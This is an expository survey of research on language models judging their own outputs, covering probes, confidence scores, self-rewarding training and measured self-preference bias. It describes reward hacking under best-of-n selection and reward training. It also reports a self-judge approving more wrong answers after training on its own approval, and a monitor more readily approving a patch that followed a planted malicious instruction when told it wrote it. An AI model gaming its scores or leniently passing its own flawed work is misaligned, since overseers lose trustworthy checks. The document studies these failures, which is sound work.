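# Risks of using a model's own internal representations as the judge of its outputs

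## How a model can be made to score its own outputs

Self-judging means using a language model to score its own output. For example, a coding assistant might write a change to a program and then rate whether the change is safe to merge, or a chatbot might answer a question and attach a confidence to the answer. Training can also use a model's scores of its own answers to make it more likely to repeat the ones it scored highly. The model is the generator when it produces text, and whatever assigns the score is the judge. The judge can be the same model under a new prompt, a formula applied to the model's output probabilities, or a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. In all these arrangements, whatever caused the generator's mistake may also cause the judge to miss it.

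### Tokens, hidden states and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A program draws the next token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again for the token after that.

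A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce logits. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token is a hidden state, or internal representation. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern these computations. They then stay fixed, while the hidden states change with each input. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model examined in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), has 1.72 billion weights, 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state.

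Models first learn by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Later training often uses a reward, a number that scores a whole output. The model writes several outputs, each gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. For code and mathematics, a program can compute the score by running tests or checking the final answer. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) points out that many other tasks have no easy check of this kind. For those tasks, developers usually use a model trained to predict human preferences or a language model prompted to act as a judge.

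In self-rewarding optimisation, a model scores its own answers, with no outside judge. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the same model writes several answers to each question and scores them. Training uses the scores to form pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, then updates the model on those pairs. The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round.

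To check any such score, a researcher needs an oracle, a trusted standard such as unit tests, an answer key or human labels. In practice, researchers often use a substitute. Zhu and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-5 as the oracle for open models of 3 to 8 billion weights, which is reasonable but still relies on one model to evaluate another. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what their independent check measures rather than treat it as the truth without saying so.

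### One wrong answer, scored three ways

Suppose a model is asked who the third president of the United States was and answers "James Monroe" instead of the correct answer, Thomas Jefferson. This example comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential Anthropic study of self-evaluation.

The most obvious way to score the answer is to ask the model to judge it. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and a request for a verdict, which the model gives as a word, a mark out of ten or a percentage. Kadavath and colleagues offer the model two options, (A) True and (B) False, and measure the probability of each instead of letting the model write its choice. They call the probability of "True" P(True). Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, calculates it by subtracting the logit for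 "False" from the logit for "True" and applying the logistic function to the difference. If the logits were 2 for "True" and 1 for "False", P(True) would be 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73, and the answer "Monroe" would pass.

This method uses no labels, so any ability the judge has comes from the model's earlier training. Without labels, nothing guarantees that the 0.73 means a 73% chance of being right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) treats P(True) as a probability of correctness only after recalibration on labelled questions. The score also depends on the rest of the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged short answers better when the prompt also listed other answers the model had sampled. In the Monroe example, that list contains Jefferson twice.

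A confidence readout scores an answer without asking the model to judge it. When the model generates "James Monroe", it assigns a probability to each token, say 0.4 to "James" and 0.9 to "Monroe". Researchers summarise these probabilities by their product (0.36), their geometric mean, which adjusts for length (0.6), or their lowest value (0.4). Other measures use the whole distribution at each step. Self-certainty, for example, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. The score is calculated from probabilities already produced during generation, and again no labels are needed. It measures how strongly the model favours these words in this context. A correct answer with many possible phrasings can score low because the phrasings split the probability between them, and a popular misconception can score high.

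The third way is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. A linear probe multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state by its own coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Setting the coefficients requires labeled examples. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had the model answer questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", marked each answer 1 if it matched the key and 0 if it didn't, and trained the probe to predict the mark from the hidden state. Given the hidden state at "Monroe", the trained probe estimates, without an answer key, how likely the answer is to be correct.

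The labels can come from sources other than an answer key. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on claims graded by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) used only whether the model's finished solution was correct. A probe can therefore inherit mistakes from its labeller as well as from the model it reads.

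AUROC, the usual measure for comparing such scores, is the probability that a scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, ran all three methods on base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Orgad and colleagues ran them on instruction-tuned models, shown in the "Instruct" rows below.

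| Model and question set | P(True) | Lowest answer-token logit | Probe on answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-70B, TriviaQA | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA (multi-step facts) | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

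The probe scores highest in every row, but the comparison is not quite fair because only the probe has seen labelled examples from the same question set. When Orgad and colleagues tested probes on question sets they had not been trained on, the probes rarely did better than the token logits. The near-chance results for P(True) also seem partly due to base models having had little practice at answering questions about their own answers. Phalod found that asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check itself on a set of hard science questions gave an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.555 for the length-averaged likelihood of its answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same check lowered the AUROC for the much smaller TinyLlama-1.1B from 0.562 to 0.363, which is worse than guessing. The ranking of the three methods therefore depends on the model and the task.

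### How much the judge and the generator share

The two roles are closest when the model writes and scores an action in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that writes an action and its rating in a single response from one that is asked for the rating in the next turn. The baseline pastes the action into a user's message in a fresh conversation. The weights are the same in all three setups, and the action can be too, so that only the implied authorship changes.

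When a model checks its answer in a fresh context, it no longer sees the earlier conversation, but it still has the same weights and any false associations it has learned. If one of those associations led it to answer that Monroe was the third president, the same association can also affect the check.

While the generator is being trained, a developer can instead use a frozen judge, a copy saved at the start whose weights don't change. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) points out that freezing removes drift but leaves any fixed bias in place, because the trained model started from the same weights as its judge. As a compromise, some systems set the judge's weights to a moving average of the generator's.

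A more distant judge is a related model, either from the same family or distilled from the same teacher (trained on the teacher's outputs). These relationships can be hard to separate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models Phalod tested, started from Llama's weights and was trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so it is related to both. The most distant judge is an unrelated model from another developer, though even then the two models were probably trained on much of the same public text.

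A probe has its own coefficients, but it takes the generator's hidden states as input, so it counts as a judge that shares weights with the generator. It can also stay frozen. In RLFR, Prasad and colleagues' method for using probes as a reward, the probes are applied to the original model's hidden states while training changes a copy of the model.

### Biased scores and scores that break under pressure

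Two things can go wrong with a self-score, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other.

One risk is that the judge scores the generator's own work too generously. Researchers can test for this bias by comparing the judge's scores with an oracle's on a fixed set of answers. Khullar and colleagues measured a related effect by keeping an action constant and changing where it appeared in the conversation. In one of their settings, implying that a monitor had written a code patch made it five times more likely to approve the patch, which had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files.

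The other problem arises when a process searches for outputs with high scores. Best-of-n selection does this without any training, by drawing n outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Suppose one output in a hundred contains a phrase that earns full marks regardless of quality. The phrase would barely show up in a spot check of random outputs. But among 100 draws, the probability that at least one contains it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and that output will win or tie. Reward training goes further and makes the phrase more common in everything the model writes. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. It requires only a flaw in the score and a process that keeps whatever scores well, so it can happen without intent.

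Wahi separates a judge's initial error from the error that optimisation adds by measuring the gap between the average score and the average true quality. The gap before optimisation is the initial error, and any growth in it comes from optimisation. A large initial gap can be harmless when choosing among one model's answers. For example, a judge that adds 0.2 to the true quality of everything its own model writes will still rank those answers correctly, though it would be unreliable for comparing that model with a competitor. A judge with a tiny average error can still fail badly if its errors are on outputs that a search will find.

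*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows the second kind of failure in a small model. Qwen3-4B, acting as its own judge, approved 65% of the incorrect answers in a test set. After its approval was used as the training reward, the figure rose to 89%.

A score used in training needs to be checked on the model's current outputs, because a check made before training describes answers the model may no longer give. Zhu and colleagues define self-reward fidelity as the average of 1 − |o − r| over the model's current outputs, where r is the judge's score and o is the oracle's score, both scaled from 0 to 1. For right-or-wrong scores, this is the share of outputs on which the judge and the oracle agree.

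When a model and its judge share weights, an update meant to change the answers also changes the judge. To isolate this effect, Zhu and colleagues compared self-judging with a frozen judge. The first update was identical in both runs, so any later difference came from letting the judge change.

### Why developers do it anyway

The main reason to have a model score its own outputs is that it takes little extra computation. Token probabilities require none, a probe adds one weighted sum for a hidden state the model has already computed, and a prompted verdict takes one more pass through the model. The prompted methods tested in *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) need no training, no labels and no access beyond next-token log-probabilities. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing probe rewards for 300 training steps, and estimated that using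 Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064. Speed is another reason, since a probe can return a score while the model is still writing.

Sometimes there is also no better judge available than the model itself. Human labels are expensive and their coverage is uneven, and a developer training the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a judge.

The most interesting argument for scoring outputs with a model's internals is that they may hold information that its text does not reveal. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used a probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model had no tendency to give the right answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) cites work from 2025 that reported a 40% relative gap between what hidden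 states and visible token probabilities reveal on factual questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model gave probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence.

An outside judge that sees only the finished text has no access to the model's internal representations. It is less certain that the extra information in them is about the truth. A model's own judgement of an answer usually agrees with the answer key, so a probe trained on the key may have learned to track that judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built cases in which the two conflict. In those cases, the probes often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above correct answers that it judged wrong.

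## How much models favour their own answers, and how this is measured

A model that usually votes for its own answers may do so because they are better. If one model solves 90% of a set of problems and a rival solves 50%, a perfect judge would pick the first model's answers far more often, even if the judge were the first model. The raw win rate (the share of comparisons in which a model votes for itself) therefore reflects both the quality of its answers and any bias towards them as its own. To separate the two, a researcher needs an independent way to tell which answer is better.

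### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start with a judge that sees a question and two answers, one its own and one from a reference model. They record the probability that it votes for its own answer. Accuracy here means the share of questions on which the oracle prefers the judge's answer, and the bias is the judge's average vote for itself minus that accuracy. The bias splits into two terms:

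bias = (1 − accuracy) × credit for own worse answers − accuracy × (1 − credit for own better answers)

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge picks it with an average probability of 0.85 when it is better and 0.40 when it is worse. The judge then wrongly picks its own answer in 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 of all comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The bias is the difference, 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. This equals the gap between how often the judge picks its own answer (67%) and how often that answer is better (60%).

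The two errors change the measured bias in opposite directions, so a judge can look fairer while making more mistakes. For example, if the credit it gives its own better answers fell from 0.85 to 0.73, the measured bias would almost disappear. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on the credit a judge gives its own worse answers, where harmful self-preference shows up.

The formula can also give a high bias score to a judge that picks answers at random. Both credits are then 0.5, so the bias is 0.5 minus the judge's accuracy. A weak model whose answers deserve to win 10% of the time would score 0.40 despite having no preference.

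### Tasks with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that a program can mark: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion weights, judged their own answers against those of seven other models, including GPT-4o. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

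The models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between the two abilities. They also voted for their own answers more often, and those answers were usually right. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of its votes for itself, and Llama-3.3-70B in 95.2%. On factual questions and code, the figures for both models were between 81% and 89%.

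The same models were poor judges on the few questions they got wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was correct, it preferred its own in 86% of cases on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. This harmful self-preference increased with model ability, clearly on those two tasks and more weakly on code.

Both findings can be true because strong models make few mistakes. Suppose a model and a rival give different answers to 100 problems, and the model is right on 96 of them. When asked to judge, it chooses its own answer on 94 of those 96 and on 3 of the 4 it got wrong. About 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it has also chosen three-quarters of its own wrong answers. The 97% figure may be good enough for a leaderboard, but only the three-quarters figure is relevant to a system that relies on the model to catch its own mistakes.

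A rate of 86% is too high to come from random guessing, but it doesn't show that the model favours answers because it wrote them. Whatever misled the model when it answered could also lead it to accept the same mistake from another model.

### Tasks without an answer key

Many judging tasks, such as deciding which of two replies is more helpful, have no answer key. For these, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a panel of other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) each pick the better answer, and treated their combined verdict as the gold judgement. It measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. The test used 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval (general chatbot requests), TruthfulQA and a German-to-English translation set.

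One of their comparisons shows why the panel is needed. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% when judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same pairs, and the panel gave it 54.5%. Qwen had therefore underrated itself by 2.2 points, although without the panel's figure it would have looked slightly biased in its own favour.

The method depends on the quality of its panel. On 100 instructions, the panel and human annotators agreed about the winner 74% of the time, but they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance, because both usually picked the stronger model (the panel in 66% of pairs and the annotators in 63%).

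Smaller models appeared far more biased. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct overrated its own answers by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should use larger models as judges. But a model that picked winners at random would also overrate its own answers by 41.7 points if they deserved to win about 8% of comparisons. A model with half a billion weights may well deserve to win no more than that against one with 70 billion.

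Training a model to reason at length did not reliably make it fairer. Among three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary instruction-tuned version overrated itself by 2.6 points. The two trained to reason at length, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, overrated themselves by 0.6 and 4.8 points respectively.

### The control: another model's wrong answer

An oracle can show that a judge voted for a worse answer, but not whether it did so because the answer was its own. Roytburg and colleagues designed a control to test this. It has four steps:

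1. Take a question on which the oracle ranks the judge's answer below the reference model's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own.
2. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to the reference answer.
3. Put one of those answers in place of the judge's own, keep the question and the reference answer the same, and record the judge's vote for the substitute. If several models qualify, average over them.
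4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and test whether the average difference over all such questions is above zero.

In the third step, the judge compares two answers to a question it got wrong, so the difficulty should be about the same as before, but neither answer is its own. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 an average probability of 49.7%, and other models' wrong answers about 40.3%. Authorship might explain this 9.4-point difference, but with only 29 such problems, it just missed statistical significance.

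The researchers ran the control on 16 models and 9 datasets, rebuilding the experiments of four earlier studies, including the two by Chen's groups. Most of the measured self-preference disappeared. They put the reduction at 89.6%, but describe that figure in conflicting ways. In the abstract, it seems to refer to the results that stayed significant. In the body, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. In the plain-language summary on the paper's ICML page, the figure refers to the number of reported instances.

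The results table supports the version in the paper's body. Without two sets of news summaries, the average relative drop across the remaining 50 combinations of model and dataset is 89.6%. In these results, judges gave an average probability of about 39% to their own worse answers and about 34% to other models' worse answers.

The average relative drop is slightly exaggerated because some drops exceed 100%. On MMLU, for example, Llama-3.2-3B gave other models' wrong answers more credit than its own, which counts as a drop of 167%. Capping every drop at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so the finding doesn't depend on those cases. Of the 54 results, including those for news summaries, 28 remained statistically significant.

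The bias reversed on the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 points more credit than their own. Both models were judges in a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that linked self-preference to self-recognition.

The control depends on the substitute being about as bad as the answer it replaces, because a sensible judge would give more credit to an answer that loses narrowly than to one that loses badly. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then with substitutes from models of similar overall accuracy. Both sets of results agreed with the main result but were noisier. The first check is more informative because it keeps the mistake the same and changes which model made it. Open-ended tasks are harder to control in this way because two replies can be worse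 than a third for different reasons.

The control also weakens the case for having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict as a remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges defended their own wrong answers less often when they did this. Under the control, the benefit was inconsistent, and the gap grew for some Qwen models. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B's gap was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 without.

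### Grading against a checklist

Many newer benchmarks give the judge one answer and a rubric (a checklist of requirements) instead of two answers to compare. The judge decides whether the answer meets each requirement. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether models still favour their own answers under this method.

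They measure how often the judge passes items that an answer fails according to the oracle, then divide that rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Like Roytburg and colleagues' control, the ratio compares the judge's failures with other models' failures, but unlike that control, it does not match them question by question.

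On IFEval, a set of prompts with simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1. Most were close to 1, and only two, 1.30 for Qwen3-235B and 1.08 for Gemma-3-27B, were statistically significant. The ratios were much larger for code. On LiveCodeBench, where each unit test served as a checklist item, they were 2.21 for Qwen3-4B, 5.97 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

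GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks, because the denominator, the share of other models' failures that it wrongly passed, is small. That share must be below 5%, since a judge can't wrongly pass more than 100% of its own failures. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts on code correct.

Another possible explanation is that strong models make subtler mistakes that any judge would struggle to spot. Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges had marked them correctly and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 1.84, so difficulty may explain much of its original ratio.

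They also tested HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by people. HealthBench has no objective answer key, so they used the majority vote of five large judges as the reference. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma-3-4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. A difference of four or five points could change the order of the leading models. The two Llama 4 models showed the opposite bias, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80.

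Rubrics led to much less self-preference than head-to-head votes on IFEval. They were not clearly better than asking for a single overall score. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference further but did not remove it.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers that are about equally good, so it doesn't have to establish which one is better. GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same prompt as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Human experts agreed with that classification 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

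Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline from that share, which was how often the judge chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest bias, 0.307, choosing its own answer in 74.1% of pairs compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias.

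A bias score near zero can also come from a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each model 100 pairs of answers in which one was better by at least 2.5 points. Seven of the 20 models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and several of those were close to guessing. More accurate judges were not systematically less biased. Of the 13 models that reached 80%, six had a bias above 0.08, four were below −0.08 and three fell in between.

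Subtracting the baseline probably removes less of a judge's general preference for style or length than Yang and colleagues argue. The baseline treats each answer in every pair of outside answers as the target in turn, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge favours. This corrects for judges that change their verdict when the order of the answers changes, but a judge that favours numbered lists, and writes them, would still score as self-preferring. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that it favours some quality its own answers have less of.

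To reduce the bias, they change the prompt so that the judge chooses between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of the five wins. On the four models where they tried this, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the models could still recognise clearly better answers. A 69.9% drop for LongCat-Flash-Chat accounts for much of that average.

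### A consequence: who gets the interview

Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied what happens when an applicant uses a model to write a résumé and an employer uses the same model to screen it. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, then chose between their own summary and the original. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, such as length and tone, the researchers found that GPT-4o preferred its own version by 82 percentage points, and the other large models preferred theirs by 67 to 79 points.

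Xu, Li and Jiang also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, a model picked four finalists from ten résumés, five with the human summary and five with the model's own summary for the same people. Résumés with the model's summary were shortlisted more often in every occupation, with the largest gap in sales and accounting. Xu, Li and Jiang describe them as 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, but their chart plots the difference between two percentages, so the figures seem to be percentage points.

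These figures don't isolate self-preference, because a person always wrote the competing text. When GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B judged their own summaries against each other's, the adjusted margins ranged only from −18 to +16 points, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When human annotators decided which summary was better, none of the margins between models was statistically significant. Most of the applicant's advantage over people who write their own résumés therefore seems to come from using any model, and less from using the same model as the employer.

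Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's margin from 82 to 61 points and Llama-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. Adding two small Llama models as extra voters cut GPT-4o's margin to 30 points. Some of that drop may have come from diluting GPT-4o's vote, since two extra voters choosing at random would halve the margin and make the panel less accurate.

### Tests of frontier models

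The judge models in these experiments mostly date from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic tested Claude models for self-preference in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model), and found Sonnet 4.5 the least biased of those tested. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, ranked four Claude models in the same order using an open-source tool that writes test scenarios automatically. They also ran a self-preference benchmark on 16 frontier models from several developers.

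In the Claude comparison, each scenario asks the model for a subjective decision in which one option is connected to the model itself. Claude Opus 4.1 then rates the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preference, and the tool reports the share of conversations rated 7 or higher. This evidence differs from the experiments above because the model can often tell which option is its own, and no oracle shows which option should have won. The scorer is also a Claude model, although its ratings correlated well (0.86) with human ratings on 40 hand-labelled conversations covering a range of behaviours.

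Claude Sonnet 4's measured self-preference fell when it was allowed more reasoning, mostly between the medium and high settings. It fell because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly. Declining may be the better response, but it leaves the user without a verdict.

Some 2026 results are more reassuring. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses frontier models as both judges and test subjects, found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures in their own model family. Its comparisons between models stayed stable across grading methods, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. On other biases, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from that year's LLM judges, though all five it tested still showed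 a bias related to length.

Hiding who wrote an answer may still matter for current models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten of them, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that labels identifying an answer's author can bias a judge in either direction.

### What remains after the controls

The self-preference that remains after Roytburg and colleagues' control is mostly in larger models. The Qwen2.5 family is the clearest example because it covers the widest range of sizes. The "before" columns give the average probability that a judge assigned to its own worse answers. The "after" columns give what remains, in percentage points, after subtracting the probability it assigned to other models' worse answers.

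| Qwen2.5 judge | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 | – | – |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 | – | – |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| 72B | – | – | 62.0 | 19.3 |

The AlpacaEval results agree with *Beyond the Surface* that larger judges are fairer, but the order is nearly reversed once the control is applied. The smallest models chose almost at random when their own answer was the worse one, and did the same when the worse answer was another model's. The larger models chose the worse answer less often, but more of their mistakes depended on whose answer it was.

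Model size does not fully explain the gap, which also varies by task. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gap remained at 23.3 points on MMLU and 9.0 on code, but was −3.8 on mathematics. For Gemma-2-9B, it remained at 22.9 points on AlpacaEval, but was −5.9 on MMLU.

The task matters at least as much. On mathematics, only 2 of 11 judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, kept a significant gap. On MMLU and on code, 7 of 11 did, as did 5 of 8 on AlpacaEval and all three judges tested on translation and truthfulness. Roytburg and colleagues had expected less self-preference on MMLU, where every question has a definite answer, and suggest that training may have led the models to favour certain styles of persuasion. The estimates for the strongest models are the least reliable, because those models give so few wrong answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point gap on mathematics is based on only 20 problems.

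Newer models can favour their own answers on one task and disfavour them on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned against its own answers in Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, it wrongly passed its own failing code 1.78 times as often as failing code from unrelated models, but its ratios on IFEval and HealthBench were indistinguishable from 1. The bias can also change between versions of a model. On Yang and colleagues' measure, DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias of 0.024 and its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, had 0.226. A developer who wants a model to judge its own work would therefore have to measure the bias again for that version and task.

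## Why models favour their own text: recognition, familiarity and place in the conversation

After Roytburg and colleagues controlled for question difficulty, many larger models still gave their own wrong answers more credit than other models' wrong answers. Researchers have proposed three causes for this favouritism. A judge may favour text because it recognises it as its own. It may give higher scores to any wording it finds predictable, which usually includes its own. Or it may score text more leniently when the conversation presents that text as something it has already said. Rewording an answer could help with the first two causes, while moving it to a new conversation could help with the third.

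### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections. They showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which it preferred. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence over the two.

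GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to guessing overall. GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers therefore fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further, using 500 articles) to recognise their own summaries. They report that both then passed 90% accuracy, but the average confidence scores in their appendix reach about 0.9 only for GPT-3.5, while Llama 2's highest is 0.79.

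Self-preference rose along with recognition. On XSUM, GPT-3.5's recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference for its own summaries from 0.58 to 0.90. To check whether any fine-tuning would have this effect, Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 when both training and testing used CNN/DailyMail articles. A score above 0.5 means the model leaned towards its own summary.

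| What GPT-3.5 was trained to do | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The control models fall on the same line as the others, which Panickssery and colleagues take as evidence of a real link between recognition and preference. But the result may instead arise because the prompts for the two questions are very similar and both require the answer "1" or "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary seems to have kept picking it whichever question it got, which would produce nearly equal scores in both columns. A model trained to pick its own summary may have done the same.

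Results from before the fine-tuning avoid this problem. On XSUM, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary was moderately correlated (0.41) with its preference for that summary. But Panickssery and colleagues say that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference, and that proof would need tools for studying a model's internals that did not yet exist. They also did not control for the quality of the summaries. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may favour a certain style and write in it. It would then prefer its own text for its style, whether or not it recognised the text as its own.

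Later tests also cast doubt on how well models recognise themselves. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to identify the author of each text from a list of ten possible models. Accuracy was 10.3% on one set of 1,000 texts and 10.9% on another, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Only four or five of the models ever named themselves. On the longer texts, 97.7% of all guesses went to GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. Bai and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the models associate good writing with those two families.

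The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Bai and colleagues showed the models one text at a time. When Panickssery and colleagues did the same, only GPT-4 recognised its own summaries better than chance, and it rarely claimed any summary as its own. Recognition could therefore affect head-to-head votes, where the judge compares two texts, but have little effect on grades for a single answer. It would then be a poor explanation for the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found in checklist grading, where the judge sees only one answer.

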